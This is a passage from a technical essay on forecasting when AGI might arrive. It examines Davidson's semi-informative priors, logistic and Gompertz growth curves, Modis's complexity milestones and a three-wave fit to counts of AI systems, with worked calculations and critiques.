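The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The eleven past successes he lists took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, his conservative estimate gives such a project a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or a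 first-trial probability of 1 in 300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, or a first-trial probability of 1 in 50.

Davidson sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI by estimating the chance of any technology that transforms work and society. He counts two such transformations in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That rate would suggest a tiny yearly chance, but he assumes that transformations are likelier in years with more technological progress, which raises his estimate for 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. AGI is only one possible transformation, so its own chance should be lower.

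Davidson gives the other two classes less weight. One is the transformative technologies that scientists are pursuing, of which there are perhaps ten. If each had a high chance of success, the model would predict far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. Davidson takes this as a reason to keep the first-trial probability below about 1 in 100. The other class, notable mathematical conjectures, gives about 1 in 170, which is roughly the chance that mathematicians resolve a given open conjecture in a year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

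Davidson chooses a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. With yearly trials, the central estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 9%. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Although the formula is exact, the 4% comes largely from his judgment that a 25% chance within a century is about right for a field like AI.

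The starting year makes less difference. At 1 in 300, counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting every year since 5000 BC would cut it to 0.2%, but a year in the Bronze Age should not count as a full trial. When Davidson weights earlier years by their economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 trials, and the result is about 3%.

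### When research speeds up

A model with yearly trials treats 1960, when AI had few researchers and tiny computers, the same as 2020. Its hazard rate can only fall. Davidson therefore also defines trials by the inputs to research. If r(t) is the number of trials per year at time t and N(t) is the total number so far, the yearly hazard rate is approximately

r(t) × A / (B + N(t)).

More trials per year raise the hazard rate, while the growing total of failures lowers it. Suppose a field has had one trial a year for 65 years, with A = 1 and B = 300. If it then speeds up to five trials a year and stays at that pace, the hazard rate jumps from 0.27% to 1.4%, then slowly falls. The chance of success within fifteen years is 17%, compared with 4% at the old pace.

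Davidson counts researcher-years, the total years of work by all AI researchers. Equal percentage increases in this total count as the same number of trials, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100 to 200. This allows for diminishing returns, and it suits a forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If he used Laplace's rule and counted each researcher-year as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 71%.

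The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson counts a year of growth at that rate as one trial. AI papers grew by about 11% a year, so AI research gets roughly 2.6 trials a year. That makes 164 failures by the end of 2020 and 41 new trials by the end of 2036. With B = 300, the chance of AGI by then is 41/505, or 8%. This is only double the chance at one trial a year, because the faster pace also increases the number of past failures.

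Davidson then counts trials by the computing power used in the largest training run. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. From this, he infers that 1% more researcher-years is equivalent to about 5% more computing power, so each increase of roughly 20% in computing power counts as one trial. The estimate is based on a single task, and he calls the argument only suggestive.

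Davidson also tries two estimates based on biology. One gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years, about 10^24 operations. The other sets the even chance at 10^41 operations, an estimate for all of the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The evolutionary estimate gives the higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%, despite its much larger requirement. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Under the lower requirement, AGI would have had nearly even odds of arriving by then, so its absence is strong evidence against that estimate. For the evolutionary estimate, Davidson counts trials only from 10^21 operations, which AI developers had recently passed, so few trials had failed.

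The table gives his results by method.

| Method | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson combines the three methods using weights that he makes clear are guesses. His central estimate starts with 30% on each method and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights on the fact that AGI had not been developed by 2020, so a method that gave early AGI a higher probability loses weight. His low estimate leaves out the method based on computing power and puts 20% on AGI being impossible.

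These figures date from 2021, so they include no failures after 2020, and some of their growth assumptions now look far too low. Davidson's central case assumes that by 2036 developers will spend $1 billion on the largest training run and that computing power will cost a hundredth of its 2020 price. Together, these assumptions imply a training run using about 20,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3. The largest training run would pass that level after about six years, around the start of 2027, if its computing power grew fivefold a year, which is in the middle of the range the RAND review gives for the period since 2010.

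If each 20% increase counts as one trial, fivefold annual growth amounts to about nine trials a year. About 280 trials would have failed by then, so the hazard rate would be 9/580, or about 1.5% a year. This is more than five times the rate when each calendar year is a trial, even though the model counts all recent progress as failed trials.

### Guessing how much is left

Davidson makes no claim about how far AI research has come. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that his framework makes little sense for a forecaster who knows what fraction of the work is done, and points to the Median Group's model, first published in 2018, as an attempt to use such a fraction.

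The model's estimate depends heavily on the user's guess at the share of insights that researchers have already found. Suppose the number found was zero in 1945 and has grown at a constant rate since. If researchers had found a share s of the insights by the end of 2026, after 81 years, finding the rest at that rate would take another 81 × (1 − s)/s years.

| Share of insights already found | Years left | AGI arrives in |
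|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2035 |
| 75% | 27 | 2053 |
| 50% | 81 | 2107 |
| 25% | 243 | 2269 |
| 10% | 729 | 2755 |

A list of past insights cannot tell the user which row is right, because it contains only the insights that researchers have found. The user can spread the guess over many values instead. According to Epoch AI, one option is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. If researchers have found k insights, the chance that AGI needs more than x in total is then (k/x)^α, where a smaller exponent α means that the user expects more to be missing. If n years of steady discovery produced the k insights, the chance of AGI within T more years is

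1 − (n/(n + T))^α.

This is the gamma formula with A = α and B = 0. Setting α = 1 gives the time-invariant rule. The table shows its results for a forecast made in 2018, 73 years after 1945.

| Exponent α | Chance that researchers have already found at least half | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 52% |

An exponent of about 0.23 roughly reproduces the model's forecasts of 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, as well as the 4% by 2030 that Epoch AI lists. This exponent implies that AGI probably needs about twenty times as many insights as researchers had found by 2018. The low forecast therefore comes from a very pessimistic guess about how many insights are missing, and the historical record does little to support or refute that guess.

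The match between the formulas also shows that the earlier contrast between a required number of breakthroughs and a fixed chance per breakthrough depends on what the forecaster knows. A required number makes the probability rise sharply only if the forecaster knows the number. A forecaster with little idea of it gets much the same forecast as if every breakthrough had the same unknown chance of being decisive. Davidson found something similar when he modelled AGI as a series of steps. Because the forecaster didn't know how many steps were left, the yearly chance after a few decades was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model.

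### Progress that the models leave out

The main objection to these models is that they don't account for visible progress. With yearly trials, the estimated hazard rate falls by the same amount in a year when AI improves dramatically as in a year when nothing happens. The Median Group's model relies on the user's guess about progress. Davidson accepts that his framework excludes evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving, and that some people consider this the most important evidence.

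In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. When he ruled out AGI until the end of 2028, his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 roughly halved. But the same kind of evidence raises the estimate when AI systems improve faster than a forecaster expected.

Davidson replies that he meant the model only as a starting point. He calls it an outside view, which relies on comparable cases, and expects forecasters to update it with an inside view, which looks at the steps that AGI requires and at how current systems perform. Suppose the progress we have seen is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of AGI by 2036 then rise tenfold, so his low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18% become 9%, 47% and 69%. If that progress were a hundred times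 as likely, they would become 50%, 90% and 96%.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A forecaster who starts with a low probability should ask for better evidence, and the starting probability still makes a large difference when the ratio is ten. But the ratio is another judgment. Nobody has observed AI progress in the last decade before AGI, so we have no record from which to judge whether ten or a hundred is closer. If it is a hundred, the choice between 8% and 18% hardly matters, and most of the effort spent on the reference classes was wasted.

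Forecasters seem to have moved towards the inside view. In Epoch AI's review, the median date was 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors forecast and after 2100 for Davidson's model. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, later shortened its AGI forecast considerably, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from outside-view to inside-view models. The simplest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming and does not use the years without AGI.

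## Growth that levels off: logistic and modified logistic curves

The exponential trend in a Poisson regression rises forever, which no real process can do. Bacteria run out of food, epidemics run out of people to infect, and new products run out of customers. The logistic curve describes this kind of growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. A forecaster who applies it to AI has to estimate the ceiling and judge whether AGI lies below it.

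The physicist Theodore Modis has long used logistic curves to forecast technology. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that everything in nature that seems to grow exponentially turns out to follow an S-shaped curve. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects accelerating technology to lead to a "singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

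One of Modis's examples is AIDS in the United States. In the late 1980s the disease's share of all deaths was growing exponentially, and some people feared for humanity's survival. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the data up to 1988 and got a ceiling of 2.3%. The share levelled off around 1995, as the curve predicted, and later fell as treatments improved.

His forecast for the internet was less successful. He expected the share of people online outside the US and the EU to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He thought a second wave would come only after about a decade of slow growth, once poorer countries had the necessary infrastructure. But growth continued without this pause, and by the early 2020s about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

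### The logistic equation

Let N be the level of whatever is growing, such as the number of breakthroughs so far. Let K be the ceiling and r the growth rate when N is still small. The logistic equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

The factor N means that growth builds on what already exists, as when old discoveries help researchers make new ones. The factor 1 − N/K is the fraction of the ceiling that remains. It starts close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential at first. As N approaches K, it shrinks to zero and growth stops.

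To solve the equation, write f for N/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Then df/dt = rf(1 − f). The log-odds of f, ln(f/(1 − f)), change at the rate (df/dt)/(f(1 − f)), which is simply r. So the log-odds rise in a straight line. If m is the time when f is one half, then ln(f/(1 − f)) = r(t − m), which rearranges to

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m))).

Growth is fastest at the midpoint m, when N is half of K and rises by rK/4 a year. The curve is symmetric, so growth is as fast ten years after the midpoint as ten years before it. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years. For example, with a ceiling of 1,000 breakthroughs and r = 0.2, this takes 22 years, and the fastest growth is 50 breakthroughs a year.

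Early on, a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential one, so it is hard to estimate the logistic's ceiling from early data. Modis calculates that the exponential is only 15% higher when the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling. At the logistic's midpoint, the exponential is twice as high.

Modis also uses the curve to argue that a technology that already has a serious effect on society can grow roughly tenfold at most, because in his view nothing has such an effect before it reaches about 10% of its ceiling. In his most extreme example, the factor is 14. Computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's leading processor had about a million transistors around 1990, when personal computers were already common in offices, and about three billion in 2012. Even if the rule were right, a further tenfold increase might be enough for AGI.

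### Why market shares fit so well

The logistic curve has its best record with market shares. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, studied how new products replace old ones that meet the same need. They expect the log-odds of the new product's market share to rise in a straight line over time, which makes forecasting easy. If a product has 2% of the market in one year and 5% three years later, its log-odds have risen from −3.89 to −2.94, or by 0.32 a year. At that pace it will have half of the market about nine years after reaching 5%, and 90% about sixteen years after reaching 5%.

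Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions. Going from 10% to 90% of the market took 10.5 years for a new type of steel furnace and 58 years for synthetic rubber. When Fisher and Pry rescaled the 17 cases to the same speed, nearly all the data lay close to one line. The main exception was synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort sped up its adoption. The list also includes plastic replacing metal in cars, with a midpoint in 1981, ten years after Fisher and Pry published, but most car bodies are still metal.

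Market shares have a known ceiling of 100%. Peterka stresses that the model describes shares and not total production, which depends on many outside influences and is much less regular. A count of AI breakthroughs is more like total production. Nobody knows the ceiling for that count, so the forecaster has to estimate K from the same data as r and m.

### Changing the shape of the curve

Many records do not fit a plain logistic curve, so forecasters add parameters. The simplest addition is a starting level N₀:

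N(t) = N₀ + A / (1 + exp(−r(t − m))).

The modified logistic curve climbs from N₀ to N₀ + A, which suits a field that had some achievements before its main growth began. The log-odds plot is a straight line only after the forecaster subtracts N₀ from the level.

In 1959 F. J. Richards proposed a family of curves with an asymmetry exponent ν:

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^ν).

Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where N/K equals (1 + ν)^(−1/ν). When ν = 1, the curve is the ordinary logistic curve and the inflection point is at 50% of the ceiling. The inflection point is at 58% when ν = 2 and at 44% when ν = 0.5. As ν approaches zero, the inflection point approaches 37% and the curve becomes a Gompertz curve.

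The exponent ν can change a forecast considerably. Suppose growth has just started to slow after 100 breakthroughs. The ceiling is 173 if ν is 2, 200 if ν is 1, and 225 if ν is 0.5. Choosing the ordinary logistic curve, where ν is 1, means assuming that half of the breakthroughs are still to come when growth starts to slow.

A third modification adds several logistic curves together:

N(t) = N₀ + Σ Kᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

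Each wave has its own ceiling Kᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. The width is 1/r, so a larger value means slower growth.

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found six waves of growth in the number of transistors per unit of area on Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Together, the six waves increased density at least a millionfold. An engineer who fitted a single logistic curve during one of the early pauses would have concluded that growth was almost over.

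Kurzweil's theory relies on such waves. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that each one helps people build the next, so the cascade of S-curves as a whole grows exponentially.

Modis replies that the waves form a larger S-curve. He says they get longer until the middle of the larger curve and shorter after it, so shrinking product lifetimes are a sign that a technology is nearing its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, and the next two versions were on course to last little more than half as long. He concluded that the technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012 and would reach its limit by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 later went six years without a successor, longer than XP, so XP was not the peak.

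Kurzweil agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but he thinks it will stop only after the singularity. To show that it will stop sooner, a forecaster would have to find the ceiling of the whole series of waves, which is harder than finding the ceiling of one wave.

### Modis's milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to do this for the whole history of the universe. He collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one by Modis himself, and grouped them into 28 milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

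To estimate how much complexity each milestone added to the world, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which makes the added complexity proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. Modis's "complexity" measures only how close together the milestones are.

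The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades, so he plotted complexity against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. He fitted an exponential curve, in which each gap is a little less than half as long as the one before, and a logistic curve, in which the gaps shrink up to a midpoint and then lengthen again. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022) gives these dates for the next five milestones.

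| Milestones after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The 2002 paper gives slightly later logistic dates of 2038, 2083 and 2152, because Modis counted from 2000 instead of 1995.

Modis preferred the logistic fit, partly because the exponential one puts all future milestones into less than 26 years. He reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential. These levels measure how compatible each curve is with the data, not how likely it is to be right, and both are acceptable. Even allowing for its one extra parameter, the logistic curve fits clearly better, with a chi-squared (a measure of misfit) of 20.2 compared with 28.3. But Modis notes that the two curves differ noticeably only at the most recent data point, and in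 2002 he had assigned the error for such recent points arbitrarily.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also presents both readings of his milestones, as the first half of a logistic curve and as a run-up to a singularity.

Later events were a better test. By 2022 all five exponential dates had passed, and in Modis's judgment nothing comparable to the internet or nuclear energy had happened. This counts against the exponential fit, although Modis both decided what counted as a milestone and favoured the logistic curve. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

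Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. The gap was therefore 28 years, compared with 38 in the logistic forecast and 13 in the exponential one. The logistic forecast was closer, but it was ten years too late.

He then refitted the curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He added new data for this fit, including 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. The new fit puts the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the following one in 2085–2092. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) again forecasts a milestone around 2050 and suggests that it will consist of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

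Modis's own dates do not yet show a decline in complexity, though he says it is now at its peak and will soon fall. The last five gaps between milestones in his 2026 list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are shrinking more slowly than an exponential would require, but they have not begun to lengthen. The peak has also moved, and each fit put it close to the latest milestone. In the 2002 fit it came just before the internet milestone, and in the new one it comes about three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI.

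Another problem with the list, which Modis discusses, is that people remember recent events better than old ones. Someone once told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. If people forget most old milestones, the record will seem to accelerate even when the true rate is constant. He replies that people do remember the very greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onward. This partly answers the objection, but it also means that a three-parameter curve depends on about six events.

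Modis also suggests a possible cause of the slowdown. World population growth peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve follows it with a delay of about 25 years, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that population decline implies innovation decline. But that argument is about a falling population, and when growth merely slows, the number of possible innovators still rises. The link between population and innovation would also weaken if AI systems did more of the research.

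The logistic fit puts AGI around 2050 if AGI counts as the next milestone in the list. If AGI is instead a later stage of the 2023 AI milestone, the fit gives no date for it.

### Three waves of AI systems

Jin and colleagues fit such a sum of waves to Our World in Data's running total of well-known AI systems. They use three waves because AI research has had three booms, separated by two slumps. A standard algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to minimize the squared differences between the curve and the data.

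| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.2 | 1957.3 | 2.25 |
| Second | 63.4 | 1993.3 | 7.32 |
| Third | 1,664.9 | 2024.5 | 4.33 |

Jin and colleagues do not report a starting level. Their published statistics match a model with nine parameters, three for each wave, so the starting level was probably zero.

The forecast follows from these numbers. In 2023 the third wave is 1.46 years before its midpoint, so it has contributed 1,664.85 / (1 + exp(1.46/4.33)), or 693 systems. The first wave adds 15 and the second 62, for a total of about 771. By 2040 the third wave has contributed 1,620 systems and the total is about 1,699, or 2.2 times the 2023 level.

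The number of new systems per year peaks at 96 in 2024, then falls to 28 by 2035 and 10 by 2040. Because the curve is symmetric, the last two rates match those of 2014 and 2009. Jin and colleagues call the last part of each wave its saturation stage. For the third wave, this stage runs from 2032 to 2040, as the wave rises from 86% to 97% of its ceiling. This is why they expect a plateau between 2035 and 2040, unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough.

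Jin and colleagues checked this result against other data. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers on a preprint server has a midpoint of 2024.9, close to the third wave's midpoint. Curves for the number of internet users and the number of transistors on graphics chips level off after 2035. They infer that training data and computing power will become bottlenecks.

However, the series for AI systems and papers both end in 2023, before the midpoints of the fitted curves. The paper count had reached only 35% of its estimated ceiling by then. Neither series includes the years in which growth is supposed to slow, so the agreement between the two midpoints is weaker evidence than it seems.

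### How good is the evidence for a plateau?

Jin and colleagues compared their three-wave model with four others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower value is better. For the total number of systems, the three-wave model scores 168.55, an ordinary logistic curve 371 and an exponential 444. Jin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that AI will not keep growing exponentially.

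The exponential was a weak model to compare against. Judging by the published AIC and error figures, it seems to have had only one adjustable parameter, while an ordinary exponential has two, a starting level and a growth rate. It also had to fit the whole period from 1950, including both slumps, with a constant growth rate. Its poor score shows that AI has not grown at one steady rate since 1950, which hardly anyone claims. It is much weaker evidence about whether the current boom is slowing.

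Jin and colleagues also compared the two curves on the recent boom alone, using counts of papers about large language models. The logistic curve had the higher R². But an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit worse than the best exponential.

The closest rival was a log-periodic power law, which scored 168.88. A difference of 0.33 in AIC corresponds to odds of only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the three waves. Researchers have used this formula to describe financial bubbles. A common version is

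y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^z × [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)],

where t_c is a critical date. In its usual form, growth accelerates towards that date while the ups and downs come closer and closer together. The formula has no value after t_c, when something else has to take over, such as a crash in a financial market. In the simplest version, with z = −1 and no ups and downs, the level doubles whenever the remaining time halves. If the critical date were 2045, a count that stood at 771 in 2023 would double by 2034 and double again by the middle of 2039.

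Two curves that fit the total about equally well can therefore imply different outcomes, one a plateau and the other a literal singularity. Jin and colleagues do not give the critical date of their fit, so we cannot compare the two forecasts directly. The wave model has an average percentage error of 3%, compared with 15% for the power law. It also scores better when Jin and colleagues separately fit systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. For the company series, the AIC difference of 4.8 means odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of the wave model. These results are evidence for waves in the past, but they don't show how high the current wave will go.

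The three-wave model's nearly perfect R² adds little evidence for the model, because a running total can only rise and almost any rising curve will follow it closely. Even the exponential that Jin and colleagues reject has an R² of 0.945. If systems appeared at random for sixty years, averaging ten a year, the yearly counts would have no trend, but a straight line through the running total would typically have an R² of about 0.999. Each total also includes the counts from all earlier years, so the errors in neighbouring years are correlated, whereas the fitting method assumes they are independent.

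The published confidence intervals are far too narrow. Jin and colleagues calculate them with a formula for straight-line regression, which leaves out the uncertainty in the ceilings, midpoints and widths. With their error variance, this formula gives a 95% interval for 2040 of no more than about three systems either way. If 928 further systems arrived as a Poisson process, random variation would give a 95% range of about 60 either way, even if the curve were known exactly.

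The results for the separate categories show how uncertain the ceiling is. In 2023 the fitted curves for universities, companies and collaborations add up to 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 from the curve for the total. But by 2040 they add up to only 1,247, compared with 1,699 from the curve for the total. The peak dates are also inconsistent. Growth in the latest waves peaks in 2017.6, 2022.8 and 2021.7 for the three categories. If growth is already slowing in every category by 2023, the total cannot be growing fastest in 2024.

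The table compares the two forecasts with a third, in which the total keeps growing at the model's rate for 2023, about 13% a year.

| Forecast | New systems in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026 | Total by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One three-wave curve for the total | 95 | 96 | 95 | 1,699 |
| Separate curves for the three categories | 83 | 76 | 67 | 1,247 |
| Steady growth of 13% a year | 99 | 112 | 127 | about 6,100 |

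By 2026 the predicted yearly counts differ enough for a test, provided that the list's maintainers apply the same standards as before. The predicted running totals of 1,057, 994 and 1,110 are less useful, because a slightly stricter or looser definition of a well-known system could hide the difference. Even a yearly count close to 95 would not confirm the plateau, since the large drop comes only in the 2030s.

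Data for recent years may also be incomplete, because a system can take time to become well known. Patent data may have the same problem. Maghsoudi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies*, fitted S-curves to nine groups of patents on connected devices and found that eight reach saturation between 2023 and 2027. They attribute this to common standards, market consolidation and a burst of digital investment during the pandemic. But patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so unless researchers correct for the delay, the latest counts are too low and the fitted curves level off too early.

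The choice of curve also changes the estimated chance of AGI. If each system has a one in a thousand chance of being decisive, the separate curves give a 38% chance of AGI by 2040, compared with 60% from the single curve.

### The next wave

All these forecasts except steady growth assume that no fourth wave begins before 2040. Jin and colleagues state this assumption, but they expect a new wave eventually, since each earlier one began before the last had ended. They describe their outlook as pessimistic in the short term and optimistic in the long term. However, their model cannot estimate when the next wave will start or how large it will be. Peterka likewise notes that the market-share model cannot forecast the birth of a new technology, so the user has to add each one by hand.

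A forecaster in 2000 who knew the exact parameters of the first two waves would have predicted a levelling off at about 79 systems. The third wave had produced only about six systems by then, too few to stand out. By 2023 the total was nearly ten times the predicted ceiling. The sizes of past waves are little help in predicting the size of the next one, because the second was about four times as large as the first and the third was 26 times as large as the second.

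A fourth wave might also be hard to recognise while it is happening. Jin and colleagues count large language models as part of the third wave. A forecaster who considered them a new technology would start a fourth wave around 2020, which would give the third a much lower ceiling. Fitting the curve cannot settle this, because the forecaster chooses the number of waves beforehand.

Jin and colleagues treat the slope of the curve as the speed of AI development, but their count, like the lists of basic innovations, weights every entry equally. If training became so expensive that companies released fewer but much more capable systems, the count would level off while AI kept improving. The number of well-known systems could therefore plateau by 2040 even if AGI arrived before then.

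## Slower levelling off: Gompertz curves

A logistic curve slows down exactly as quickly as it sped up. Forecasters often use a Gompertz curve, the limiting case of the Richards family, for processes that take off fast and then approach their ceiling slowly. Fitted to the same record, a Gompertz curve usually predicts more future breakthroughs than a logistic curve does.

The Gompertz distribution shares the curve's name but implies a very different forecast.

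### The Gompertz equation

Let N again be the number of breakthroughs so far and K the ceiling. The Gompertz equation is

dN/dt = cN ln(K/N).

The Gompertz equation replaces the logistic equation's 1 − N/K with ln(K/N), the natural logarithm of how many times larger the count can still become. This factor is 4.6 for a field at 1% of its ceiling, 2.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 90%.

To solve the equation, write u for ln(K/N). Since K is constant, du/dt = −(dN/dt)/N = −cu. So u shrinks by the same percentage every year, and u = B exp(−ct), where B is its value at time zero. Because N = K exp(−u),

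N(t) = K exp(−B exp(−ct)).

Yearly growth, cN ln(K/N), is greatest when ln(K/N) = 1. The inflection point is therefore at K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve.

The proportional growth rate of a Gompertz curve is cB exp(−ct), so it falls by the same percentage every year from the start. In a logistic curve, the rate hardly changes until the level is a sizeable fraction of the ceiling. If r is 20%, a logistic count that has reached 10% of its ceiling still grows by 18% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the early part of a logistic curve looks like a straight line, while a Gompertz curve bends from the beginning.

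The table compares two curves that both take 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| Part of the curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% of the ceiling | 10.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% to 50% | 10.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 50% to 90% | 10.0 years | 12.2 years |
| 90% to 99% | 10.9 years | 15.2 years |

The Gompertz equation fails at very low levels because its proportional growth rate has no upper limit there. Cancer researchers have used the curve for tumours since the 1960s and know this problem well, since there is a limit to how fast cells can divide. In one of their models, small tumours grow exponentially, then follow the Gompertz equation above a certain size.

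### What the choice does to the ceiling

Suppose a forecaster knows the current count N, its proportional growth rate g, and the percentage s by which g is falling each year. In a Gompertz curve, s is simply c, and g = c ln(K/N), so

K = N exp(g/s).

In a logistic curve, g is r(1 − N/K) and falls by rN/K a year. These two add up to r, which gives

K = N(1 + g/s).

The next table applies both formulas to a field with 100 breakthroughs, where the count is growing by 20% a year.

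| Yearly fall in the growth rate | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 267 | 529 |
| 10% | 300 | 739 |
| 8% | 350 | 1,218 |

The Gompertz ceiling is much higher than the logistic one and much more sensitive to errors. A short record of breakthroughs will rarely show whether growth is slowing by 8% or 12% a year, but the Gompertz ceiling is more than twice as high at 8% as at 12%.

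### When a forecaster would prefer it

In *Gompertz Curves with Seasonality*, Franses (1994) considers the Gompertz curve particularly useful when a product's introduction and take-off are shorter than its maturity. This can happen when enthusiasts buy at once and everyone else decides slowly. In *Modeling Use Diffusion*, Hamblin, Miller and Saxton derived two equations for the spread of cultural forms, both allowing for people who imitate others and people who give up. The equation that leads to a Gompertz curve fitted their 17 cases better than the one that leads to a logistic curve.

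A similar argument might apply to AI research. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, the proportional growth rate should start falling well before the field nears its ceiling. A logistic curve is more natural when growth continues freely until some fixed supply runs low.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives another reason to expect early slowing. It models AI capability as the product of several technologies, each following its own logistic curve. The proportional growth rate of capability is then the sum of the technologies' proportional growth rates, so it drops each time one of them levels off. Between the first and last of these slowdowns, growth slows gradually as it does on a Gompertz curve, though the two curves are not exactly the same. New technologies could restore the lost growth, and then neither curve would be right.

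### The Gompertz distribution

The Gompertz distribution describes ages at death under Gompertz's law of mortality. To use it for AGI, a forecaster replaces death with the arrival of AGI and assumes the hazard rate is h exp(bt), where h is the rate now and b is its yearly growth rate.

The area under this hazard curve over t years is (h/b)(exp(bt) − 1). The Poisson formula for at least one event then gives

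P(AGI by t) = 1 − exp(−(h/b)(exp(bt) − 1)).

With h = 2% and b = 10%, this gives the last column of the table.

| Years from now | Hazard rate stays at 2% | Hazard rate starts at 2% and grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 29% |
| 20 | 33% | 72% |
| 30 | 45% | 98% |

The median wait is 35 years at the constant hazard rate and 15 years at the growing one. After 30 years, the growing rate would be 40% a year.

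A rising Poisson trend and a fixed chance p that each breakthrough is decisive also produce a Gompertz distribution. Breakthroughs arrive at a rate of exp(a + bt), so the hazard rate of AGI is p exp(a + bt), which equals h exp(bt) with h = p exp(a). For the basic innovations in the earlier example, b is 1.05%, and a p of 1% gives an h of about 4.6% at the end of 2026. The formula then gives about a 72% chance of AGI by the end of 2050, as the earlier table did.

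If b is negative, the area under the hazard curve is finite, so AGI may never arrive. A hazard rate that starts at 2% and falls by 5% a year gives a 33% chance that AGI ever arrives.

All these figures treat h as known. If it is unknown, the gamma prior for an event that has never happened still works, with parameters A and B. After n years without AGI, the estimated hazard rate is

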